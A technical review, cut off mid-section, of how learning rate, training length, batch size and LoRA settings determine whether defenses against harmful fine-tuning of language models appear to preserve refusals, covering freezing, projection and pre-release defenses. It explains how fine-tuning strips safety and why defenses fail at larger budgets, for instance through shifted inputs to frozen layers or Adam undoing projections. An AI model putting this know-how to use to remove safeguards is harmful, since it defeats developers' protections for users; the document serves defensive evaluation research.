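# How learning rate and training length decide whether fine-tuning defenses appear to preserve safety

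## Fine-tuning, safety defenses and the settings of a training run

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge set of documents, and at that stage it does not reliably refuse requests. Its developer then trains it further on conversations. This second stage includes safety training, which papers usually call safety alignment. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer, until the model refuses harmful requests by default. Fine-tuning is any later training, typically on a far smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose, such as answering a company's support tickets or solving school mathematics problems. The fine-tuner may be an ordinary customer or someone who wants to remove the refusals.

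Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals whether the training data is harmful or harmless. It changes the weights, the numbers inside the network that safety training adjusted, to make the new examples more likely. Unless the data includes refusals, this objective doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) published some of the first measurements in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and gave each model 330 prohibited instructions before and after, with GPT-4 grading the answers from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama-2. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of harmless everyday instructions and answers, raised the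 share from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

It is less clear why harmless data makes models less safe. Qi and colleagues suggested that the network overwrites old learning with new ("catastrophic forgetting"), or that training only for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar dataset, for five passes through the data, and repeated each run with five random seeds. In every case the fine-tuned models fulfilled more unsafe requests than the originals. When the researchers instead trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness was much lower. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from what is new in the content or format of the answers, and much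 less from updating the weights itself. Not all harmless data has this effect. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that training on SST2, a set of sentences labeled by sentiment, hardly changed the share of harmful answers.

### The settings of a training run

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, works out how the error on them would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a little way downhill:

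new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the update subtracts it, and the learning rate scales the step. Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still scales the result. Batch size is the number of examples used for each step. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The training budget is the total amount of training the fine-tuner does, measured in steps, epochs, tokens or computation, depending on the paper.

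The learning rate often changes over a run, following a plan called the schedule. In a common schedule, the rate climbs from zero to a peak during the first steps, called the warm-up, and then declines. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, fine-tuned open models on harmful data with a warm-up of 337 steps and a decline that follows a cosine curve. They repeated every run at peak rates of 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. If a paper gives a single learning rate for such a run, it is normally the peak, and most steps use a lower rate.

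The number of training steps equals the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. Their dataset had 9,000 examples and each step used eight of them, so one epoch took 1,125 steps and the full run of three epochs took 3,375.

When a paper gives its training length only in epochs, it helps to convert them to steps. Fraser and colleagues trained on 14,624 examples at a batch size of 64, or about 229 steps an epoch. Their five epochs contain roughly as many updates as one epoch in the experiments of Zloczower and colleagues, though each update averages over 64 examples rather than eight. The smallest attack that Qi and colleagues ran on Llama-2 used ten harmful examples in one batch for five epochs, so it took only five steps, and it brought the share of worst-grade answers to 50%. Product documentation can also confuse the two units. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini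 models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the instruction for the field "Number of epochs" is to enter the number of steps.

One more choice changes what a learning rate means. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from an AI company, writes it as

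W′ = W + γBA

where W is one of the model's weight matrices, B and A are two much thinner matrices that the fine-tuner trains, and γ is a constant. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers; a LoRA of rank 16 (rank being the width of the thin matrices) adjusts about 131,000. B starts at zero, so the model starts out exactly as the developer left it.

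Thinking Machines tried many learning rates for both methods and found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A peak of 10⁻⁴ is therefore not unusual with LoRA, but it would be very high with full fine-tuning. The official recipe for Llama-2 used 2 × 10⁻⁵, and Qi and colleagues called 5 × 10⁻⁵ aggressive. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people who switch to LoRA often keep the rate they used for full fine-tuning, which is about ten times too low. So readers need to know which method was used to tell whether a defense tested "at 10⁻⁵" faced an ordinary run or a weak one.

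### Defenses before, during and after fine-tuning

A defense is a method meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after someone fine-tunes it. Huang and colleagues list nearly forty defenses in their survey and sort them mainly by when they act.

Some act before release, by changing the safety training so that later updates do less harm. Vaccine, one of the earliest, trains the model to keep refusing while the training program disturbs its internal activations in the most damaging direction it can find. TAR rehearses the attack instead. In the simplified form that Huang and colleagues give, the developer looks for weights w that minimize

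f(w) − λ · h(w − α∇h(w))

Here f is a loss that preserves the model's ordinary abilities, h is the model's error on harmful answers, and the expression inside the second bracket is the model after one simulated step of harmful training. Minimizing the objective raises the error on harmful answers after that step, and λ sets the weight of this term. The step size α is a learning rate, and the full method simulates several steps. A developer who uses TAR therefore chooses a learning rate and a training length for the simulated fine-tuning before any outside user fine-tunes the model.

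Other defenses act during fine-tuning. The provider can filter the customer's data, mix refusals into it, alter the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), or limit how far the weights move. Most methods that freeze or shield parts of the model do the last of these. They select a protected set, meaning the layers, neurons or weight directions that seem to carry refusal, and keep updates away from it. SPPFT, for example, freezes certain layers. SaLoRA uses a fixed module to steer the LoRA update away from a safety subspace, a small set of directions thought to hold the refusal behavior. ML-LR is milder and gives the more fragile parts of the network a smaller learning rate. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defenses, also places layer freezing in this stage, as a constraint on the gradient. RSN-Tune uses a protected set too, but it acts before release,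 confining safety training to neurons that general abilities do not depend on.

Other defenses repair the model after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA compares an aligned and an unaligned version of the same model, derives a safety subspace from the difference, and projects the fine-tuned update onto it. Antidote identifies the weights that seem responsible for harmful answers and sets them to zero. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes its own defense, gives two reasons for intervening this late: other methods may work only under certain fine-tuning settings, and repairing the model afterward gives the provider more control over what it releases.

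The second and third kinds of intervention, which are applied during and after fine-tuning, require central control of the run, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench*. A company has that control when it trains the model on its own servers and loses it when it publishes the weights. A well-meaning downloader can still freeze the recommended layers, but the developer cannot make anyone do so. The only defenses that every downloader receives are those the developer built into the weights before release.

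### Providers and holders of open weights

That leaves two quite different situations in which to judge a defense.

In the first, a provider sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, and the provider trains the model and keeps the weights on its own machines. In the version that Huang and colleagues formalize, customers control only their data, and the provider fixes every training setting. Real services have been a little looser. When Qi and colleagues ran their tests in 2023, OpenAI's customers could change only the number of epochs. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* later listed epochs, batch size and a learning rate multiplier, with defaults that OpenAI chose from the size of the dataset. Google Cloud's form for Gemini offers epochs, a learning rate multiplier and the size of the LoRA-style adapter. The provider still decides which settings customers can change, and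 can cap their values. It can also withdraw the service. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations new to it on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can create no new jobs from January 6, 2027.

A provider in this position can reasonably judge a defense by whether it works at the settings the provider uses. If the provider never trains above some learning rate, it need not worry that the defense fails at ten times that rate.

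In the second situation, the developer publishes the weights, and the fine-tuner chooses the data, training objective, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and number of steps. Some holders of open weights mean no harm and erode the refusals by accident, which Hossain and colleagues treat separately from malicious tampering. But the malicious case sets the standard for defenses because the attacker acts after the developer. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, the developer commits to a defense before release, and the attacker then inspects the released weights and picks a training budget in response. A result at one setting is therefore weak evidence that the defense will withstand an attacker who can try others.

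### How tests score harm and learning

Most experiments on defenses report two numbers, the harmful score and fine-tuning accuracy. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe, so lower is safer. Fine-tuning accuracy is accuracy on the task the model was fine-tuned for, such as the share of GSM8K math problems for which its final answer is correct. Both are needed because a model that has barely changed will usually keep its refusals, so it can have a low harmful score even though it has learned little of the task.

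The harmful score depends on its classifier. Huang and colleagues checked a widely used one, from the BeaverTails project, and found that it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. If those rates carry over to model answers, a harmful score of 3 or 4 may be indistinguishable from zero, and a two-point gap between defenses may not reflect a real difference.

A flag also records nothing about how useful an answer is. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a grader for that purpose while studying jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A language model reads the harmful request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales that run from 0 to 1 after conversion. Then

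StrongREJECT score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0. An answer that complies and rates 0.5 for specificity and 1 for convincingness scores 0.75. One that complies in gibberish scores 0, like a refusal. Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Simply searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.484 on average on the same 0-to-1 scale, while the StrongREJECT rubric was off by 0.012. They also trained a small model to do the grading, and Zloczower and colleagues use that version, averaging its scores over 1,000 harmful prompts.

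A model can score near zero on StrongREJECT either because it refuses or because it is incoherent, so a low score needs to be paired with a measure of general ability. Zloczower et al. and Hossain et al. both include such a measure.

Huang and colleagues require two things of a defense. The model should show low harmfulness after "sufficient steps" of fine-tuning on the user's data, and it should do about as well on the user's task as it would have done without the defense. Neither condition specifies a number of steps or a learning rate, so researchers have to choose these values for each experiment, and the choice usually affects the result. In their own demonstration, Huang and colleagues trained with LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples. They explain that they preferred this small rate partly because it kept the harmful score from rising much. They also note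 in their survey that early defenses were sensitive to the learning rate and the number of epochs. Fraser and colleagues reviewed work on how fine-tuning degrades safety and found that researchers had generally not explored the learning rate.

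## How learning rate and number of steps determine how far a model moves

The settings of a training run limit how far fine-tuning can move a model's weights. For plain gradient descent the limit follows from adding up the updates. After T steps

total change = −(η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + η_T g_T)

where η is the learning rate and g the gradient at each step. The distance between the two ends of a path is never greater than the length of the path, so

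distance moved ≤ η₁‖g₁‖ + η₂‖g₂‖ + … + η_T‖g_T‖

where ‖g‖ is the size of the gradient. The two sides are equal only if every gradient points the same way. The learning rate doesn't fix this limit alone, because one dataset may produce much larger gradients than another.

Adam, the optimizer behind most fine-tuning of language models, removes much of that dependence. For each weight it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it changes the weight by

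−η × m / √v

Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times m/√v, where m is a running average of the weight's gradient and v is a running average of the squared gradient. Making every gradient a hundred times larger would make both m and √v a hundred times larger, so the step would stay the same. The ratio normally lies between −1 and 1, so Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, treat the learning rate as an approximate upper bound on how far each weight moves in one step. The main exception is a weight whose gradient has been zero at every earlier step. With their default settings, its first nonzero gradient can move it by about 3.2 times the learning rate. AdamW, the usual variant, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but this adds little movement over a short run.

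Under Adam, a weight can move by at most roughly the sum of the learning rates over the run. The learning rate averages half its peak during both a linear warm-up from zero and a cosine decay to zero. For a peak rate r and T steps, the sum is therefore about rT/2 however long the warm-up lasts, compared with rT for a constant rate r.

The full run by Zloczower and colleagues had 3,375 steps. Over that run, Adam can move each trained parameter by at most about 0.017 with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, or about 0.17 with a peak of 10⁻⁴. For comparison, weights in a matrix with 4,096 inputs are typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size.

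These figures are upper limits because a weight reaches them only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout and stays steady enough to hold m/√v near 1. Gradients on small batches are noisy, and many steps cancel out. At the opposite extreme, where each step is equally likely to go up or down, the typical distance is the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates, which for this schedule is about 35r instead of 1,700r.

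| Peak learning rate | Every step in the same direction | Each step in a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.017 | 0.00035 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.051 | 0.0011 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.17 | 0.0035 |

Neither column is a prediction, because a weight can move even less than in the random case if later gradients keep pushing it back toward its starting value. But the two cases suggest that the learning rate and the number of steps are not interchangeable. Multiplying the learning rate by ten multiplies the movement by ten in both columns, while multiplying the number of steps by ten does so only if all the steps go in the same direction. If their directions are random, the movement grows only about 3.2 times.

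In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 30-million-parameter model with AdamW at learning rates from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻³, by default with a warm-up and cosine decay. They measured the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning and found that it was approximately proportional to the learning rate.

### Batch size

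Batch size affects movement partly by changing the number of steps. With the data and epochs fixed, a larger batch means fewer steps. If Zloczower and colleagues had used batches of 64 examples instead of eight, their three epochs would have taken 422 steps, and the ceiling on movement at a peak of 10⁻⁴ would have been 0.021, close to the ceiling for 10⁻⁵ at the batch size they used.

A larger batch also gives a less noisy gradient. The convergence analysis in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) uses the standard assumption that the variance of the gradient is at most σ²/B, where B is the batch size and σ² is a constant. Under this assumption, a batch eight times larger cuts the typical error by a factor of about 2.8. This makes individual steps larger under Adam, because noise pulls the ratio m/√v toward zero, as Kingma and Ba point out. So training with the larger batch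 takes fewer steps, but each is closer to the full learning rate, and consecutive steps cancel each other less. Which effect is larger depends on how noisy the data is.

Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning on a dataset of 10,000 reasoning examples, and that raising LoRA's rank did not help.

### Why LoRA and full fine-tuning rates are not comparable

In full fine-tuning, the ceiling applies to the model's weights. In LoRA, it applies to the entries of the two thin matrices A and B, and the model's weights change by γBA. The constant γ is usually α/k, where α is a scale factor the fine-tuner chooses and k is the rank.

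B starts at zero, and in the common set-up the entries of A start as random numbers no larger than 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The first Adam step moves each entry of B by about η, and each entry of BA is a sum of k products, so the change in a weight is at most

(α/k) × k × η × (1/√n) = αη/√n

For α = 32 and n = 4,096 this is η/2, whereas full fine-tuning would move the same weight by η. The usual change is much smaller, about 0.07η at rank 16, because the k products have mixed signs and partly cancel. This partly explains why LoRA needs a higher learning rate.

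Thinking Machines divide the starting size of A by its learning rate to estimate how many steps pass before A changes substantially. With the figures above, that is about 160 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 1,600 at 10⁻⁵. After that, both matrices are moving, and the change in the weights can grow faster than linearly with the number of steps.

Learning rates may not be comparable even between two LoRA runs. Thinking Machines show that under Adam, doubling the learning rate, doubling the starting size of the matrix A and dividing the scaling factor α by four leaves the run unchanged. Two papers could therefore report rates of 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the same training.

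The effect of rank on the best learning rate also depends on the set-up. In the Thinking Machines experiments, dividing by k made the best rate nearly independent of rank, and it changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that the best rate is either roughly constant across ranks or inversely proportional to rank, depending on how A and B are initialized and on the scale factor. The tenfold gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is therefore a good rule of thumb for the usual set-up, but not an exact conversion.

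These details affect how to read claims that LoRA preserves safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca for five epochs, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The original model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of harmful prompts. After training on 100 examples, that share rose to 75.4% with full fine-tuning and fell to 2.4% with LoRA. After training on 5,000 examples, it was 71.2% with full fine-tuning and 44.8% with LoRA.

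The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA, four times the 5 × 10⁻⁵ used for full fine-tuning. But the LoRA runs used α = 64, and doubling α has about the same effect on the earliest updates as doubling the learning rate, so by the Thinking Machines standard the ratio was closer to eight. The LoRA runs also used larger batches and so took fewer steps, about 780 compared with 1,250 on the larger dataset. General ability differed even more than safety did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, the original model scored 68.6%. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples lowered that to 28.0%, while LoRA lowered it only to 65.3%. The full fine-tuning runs did much more damage overall, and some of LoRA's apparent protection probably comes from that difference.

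### The damage that remains when updates avoid the safety gradient

How far a model can move before it stops refusing depends on the shape of its safety loss. Let L(w) be the model's error on a set of harmful prompts paired with refusals, and let d be the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. If d is small, then

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient of the safety loss, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the weights change. The gradient term is g·d, and the curvature term is ½ dᵀHd.

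Some defenses keep the fine-tuning updates orthogonal to the safety gradient, meaning at right angles to it. This makes the gradient term zero. It leaves the curvature term, which can be as large as

½ λ ‖d‖²

where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. Because the distance is squared, ten times the movement in the same direction means a hundred times the damage.

Suppose, for example, that a model has only two weights, x and y, which both start at zero, and that its safety loss is x + 50y². The safety gradient at the start points along x, so a defense that keeps updates orthogonal to it blocks changes to x and allows changes to y. If fine-tuning moves y by 0.01, the loss rises by 0.005, which a test would probably miss. If it moves y by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5.

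The gradient term may also have been close to zero before the defense removed it. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same expansion to study how a network forgets one task while learning another. When training on the earlier task has converged, the gradient of that task's loss is nearly zero, and almost all of the forgetting comes from the curvature term. If a model's safety training has also converged, removing the gradient term has little effect.

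A better defense would shield the directions with the highest curvature, as many safety subspaces are meant to do. This replaces λ in the bound with the largest curvature outside the subspace, which may be far smaller, but the damage still grows with the square of the distance. Guo and colleagues estimated how concentrated the curvature is using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. In their baseline model, the strongest direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the safety curvature in the top 64 directions, and the top five accounted for 66%. Shielding the top five would therefore leave about a third of the measured curvature exposed.

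The bound is often loose because, as Mirzadeh and colleagues point out, a network's weights can move in so many directions that movement for a new task is unlikely to line up with the sharpest one. They also found that how the earlier task is trained matters at least as much as how the later one is. Using shuffled images of handwritten digits, they compared settings meant to produce flat, low-curvature solutions with settings that were not. Forgetting averaged 1.6 when both tasks used the flat settings, 4.8 when only the earlier task did, 12.5 when only the later task did, and 19.4 when neither did. A higher learning rate can reduce forgetting if used in the earlier training, because it tends to lead to flatter solutions, but can increase forgetting if used in the later training, because it moves the weights farther.

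*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) gives a separate theoretical reason to expect that lower learning rates cause less forgetting. It derives upper limits on forgetting under gradient descent with random batches. A smaller initial learning rate and one that declines over time can each lower these limits, while the effect of the number of steps depends on the learning rate schedule.

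The hundredfold figure holds only where the expansion is accurate. When Springer, Goyal and colleagues moved small language models far from their original weights, the loss on the original training text rose substantially more than the curvature term predicted. Harmfulness scores, by contrast, can't exceed 100% and stop rising once a model complies with almost everything. Harmfulness also depends on more than distance, since it can keep rising while the distance stays constant.

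### Learning rate and the loss of earlier abilities

Springer, Goyal and colleagues' overtraining experiments are good evidence that the learning rate governs how much ability a model loses in fine-tuning, although they measured general language ability and not refusals. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned each model on ten datasets, including mathematics, code and sentiment classification, and tested how well it still predicted web text. Higher learning rates caused larger declines in that ability.

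Up to a point, higher learning rates often gave better results on the new task, so the rate that best preserved the old ability was sometimes too low for the model to learn the new task well.

They also found that models trained longer on web text lost more of that ability when fine-tuned at the same learning rate. Fine-tuning moved the models about the same distance however long the original training had been, but those trained longer were more sensitive to the movement. Random noise added to the weights produced the same pattern. The same learning rate can therefore do more damage to some models than to others, and a defense tested on an older model with less pretraining may have faced an easier problem. The effect on larger models is less certain. After instruction tuning, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than an earlier version trained on 2.3 trillion,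 but the researchers did not see this in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion.

### How orthogonality breaks down during training

A defense usually works out its protected directions once, from the weights before fine-tuning. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (a different Springer), analyze what happens when fine-tuning starts out orthogonal to such directions and then continues. They model training as a smooth path in which the weights always move straight down the slope of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time t, the change in the weights is

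−t g₀ + ½ t² H₀g₀ + smaller terms

where g₀ and H₀ are the gradient and curvature of the fine-tuning loss at the start. For plain gradient descent with small steps, t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Even if g₀ has no component along the safety directions, H₀g₀ can have one. The slope changes as the weights move, and the path bends toward the directions it began by avoiding.

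Their result needs three conditions:

- Safety depends on a small number of directions with high curvature.
- The first fine-tuning gradient is almost orthogonal to those directions.
- The bending term H₀g₀ has a component along them of at least some fixed size.

Under these conditions, movement along the safety directions grows as t². Damage grows as the square of that movement, so they conclude that the safety loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. Where this law holds, doubling the learning rate or the number of steps would multiply the damage by 16.

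The t⁴ law is less well supported than the mechanism behind it. The analysis assumes exact gradients, without batch noise or Adam, and its simplest form assumes that the starting model is already optimal at refusing, though an appendix relaxes this. The proof as written also does not establish the law, because its final bound subtracts an error that may be as large as a multiple of t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The experiments checked that the curvature is concentrated in few directions and that overlap with those directions helps predict which datasets do harm. The overlap score predicted harm fairly well for full fine-tuning but not for LoRA. None of these experiments tested how damage grows with time.

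The theorem also describes training without a defense. If a defense removes the part of every update that lies along a fixed set of directions, the weights never move along those directions, because a sum of steps orthogonal to them is also orthogonal to them. Such a defense can still fail if the important directions change as the weights move, so Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that it would have to keep recalculating them.

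A defense that projects the gradient can also fail because Adam may undo the projection. Suppose the safety direction is (1, 2) and the projected gradient is (2, −1), which is orthogonal to it. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. The update is therefore proportional to (−1, 1), which is not orthogonal to (1, 2). A defense that uses Adam has to project the final update, not just the gradient.

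Guo and colleagues found that the curvature changes quickly. They trained for about 25 steps on 100 harmless examples and measured the safety curvature again. It had grown by a factor of 11.2 in one of the last layer's matrices, although it had fallen in the middle layers. The corresponding curvature for a science question-answering task had grown by a factor of only 1.2. A map made before training of the sensitive directions would have been out of date within those 25 steps, at least at their fairly high learning rate.

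They also tested whether harmless data is safe when its gradients conflict little with safety. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data, and fine-tuned on the 100 least similar. Three versions of Llama-3.1 then gave unsafe answers to 53% to 55% of harmful prompts, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. With a second ranking method, the figures were 62% to 71%, and one version did worse than with random examples. Low conflict at the start reduced the damage in most cases but never came close to preventing it. The selected examples' gradients were not exactly orthogonal to safety, so some of the remaining damage could come from the gradient term.

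In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. Throughout the run, they measured how far the weights moved along "danger" directions, which lead from the starting model toward copies trained on harmful data. While this movement grew from 0 to 6.0, a safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. Either a curvature term or a threshold beyond which refusals fail would produce this kind of delayed collapse. The researchers also measured movement along a "safety" direction, which leads toward a copy with additional safety training. That movement stayed near zero throughout, so a monitor that tracked only this direction would have missed the collapse.

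### Frozen layers still receive changed inputs

Freezing a layer keeps its weights exactly as they were at any learning rate. It does not keep the layer's output the same, because the output also depends on what the earlier layers send it. Take a network with two layers and no other parts:

y = W₂W₁x

A defense freezes W₂, and fine-tuning changes W₁ to W₁ + D. The output then changes by W₂Dx. If both matrices are invertible, training can even reproduce the effect of any forbidden change E to the frozen layer, by choosing

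D = W₂⁻¹EW₁

since W₂(W₁ + D) is then equal to (W₂ + E)W₁. In this simple network, freezing the second layer does not restrict what the model can learn at all.

Real language models have many layers with nonlinear operations between them, so the equivalence is not exact and freezing does restrict training. But training can still change the inputs to frozen neurons. For example, a frozen neuron might trigger a refusal when its input exceeds 2, and harmful requests might normally produce an input of 3. If the earlier layers change so that the same requests produce 1.5, the neuron no longer responds, even though its weights are unchanged. The change in input grows with the movement of the earlier layers, and therefore with the learning rate and the number of steps. With a low learning rate and few steps, the input might fall only to 2.8, and freezing the neuron would appear to work.

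A defense can avoid this by freezing every layer from the input up to some point. Those layers then process a given prompt exactly as before, but the trainable layers above them can learn to use their output differently. Guo and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned all layers of a model on harmless data. The internal signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. The fine-tuned model still had much of what it needed to refuse, but the last stages of the computation overrode it.

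A language model produces each word from the prompt and the words it has already written. Once the trainable layers change the first word of the answer from a refusal to the start of a compliant reply, even the frozen lower layers process different text than they did before fine-tuning.

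## Protected layers, neurons and subspaces at higher learning rates and larger budgets

### Freezing the weights that refusals depend on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, ran one of the first direct tests of freezing. They looked for the weights that the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat relies on to refuse, then fine-tuned the model with those weights frozen.

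To find them, they gave each weight w a score

score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

where L is the model's error on harmful requests paired with refusals. The score estimates how much the error would change if w became zero. They then scored every weight again on ordinary instructions and picked out those that ranked high for safety but not for general ability. RSN-Tune depends on a similar separation. (The paper calls these single weights "neurons".) One version of the procedure selected 2.4% of the weights. Setting them to zero raised the share of harmful prompts that the model answered from 0 to 92%, while its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% to 51%.

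Refusals depend on these weights, but freezing them may not preserve refusals, because fine-tuning can still change the other weights. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuning the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. They then gave the model 100 harmful prompts and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
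|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues concluded that freezing worked only with ten examples and more than half of the weights frozen. Even then, the model answered almost a quarter of the harmful prompts. With 100 examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights changed the outcome for only five of 100 prompts, which could be chance. Counting refusal phrases tends to overstate harm, so the absolute figures may be too high, but this affects every row of the table.

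Going from ten to 100 examples probably also increased the number of training steps, by up to a factor of ten. Wei and colleagues followed Qi and colleagues' set-up but did not state the learning rate, batch size or number of epochs for this test. The table therefore can't show whether the protection failed because the data was more varied or because the model took more steps.

Wei and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen weights. They took the idea from Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that safety training taught GPT-2 to bypass the parts that produce toxic text but did not remove those parts. Fine-tuning might bypass the refusal mechanism in the same way. Wei and colleagues did not look for such routes in their fine-tuned models, and a change in the inputs to the frozen weights would give the same result.

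Either explanation is plausible, because so much of the model remained free to change. Freezing 67% of a seven-billion-parameter model leaves more than two billion trainable weights, and removing refusals takes far fewer. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the same model with a rank-8 LoRA on two attention matrices in each layer, which trains about 4.2 million parameters. When 100 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful and the rest were GSM8K math problems, the harmful score reached 56, compared with about 2 for the original model. A defense would have to freeze nearly all of the network before the fine-tuner had too few trainable weights to remove refusals.

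### Freezing whole layers

SPPFT (Li et al., 2024) freezes a few adjacent middle layers, called "safety layers", that seem to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. The layers below them remain trainable, so the inputs to the frozen layers can still change.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested SPPFT while developing their own defense, CWAC, in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*. By default, they fully fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmless examples for three epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With a batch size of one, each run took 15,000 steps. They averaged the results over three tasks: SST-2, GSM8K and AGNEWS (sorting news articles by topic).

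| Model | Harmful score, no defense | Harmful score, SPPFT | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 | 24.5 | 85.0% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 | 20.2 | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 | 36.8 | 85.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 | 19.7 | 90.7% | 84.0% |

Freezing layers prevented much of the damage in these runs, but it left harmful scores of 20 to 37 after training on harmless data. It helped less when some of the training data was harmful. With Llama-2-7B on SST-2, when 5% of the training examples were harmful, the harmful score was 40.9 with SPPFT and 72.7 without a defense. When half were harmful, the scores were 64.9 and 82.0.

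The loss in accuracy is less certain. For Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, Peng and colleagues report an SPPFT accuracy of 38.3% in their main comparison and 57.1% in a later table, and they do not explain the difference.

These results are more favorable to freezing than those of Wei and colleagues, but they are hard to compare because the two teams froze different parts of the model, trained on different data and measured harm differently. Peng and colleagues also did not report SPPFT's results at other learning rates.

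### Projection and penalties along an alignment direction

Safe LoRA and AsFT both use the alignment direction, but at different times. This direction is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model, the version before safety and other instruction training.

Safe LoRA lets fine-tuning run normally and then projects the finished update, in selected layers, onto a subspace derived from the alignment direction. A projection limits the direction of an update but not its size. If P is the projection and ΔW the update, then

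P(10ΔW) = 10PΔW

so an update ten times larger leaves ten times as much change after the projection. Any harmful component that the projection misses therefore grows with the learning rate and the number of steps.

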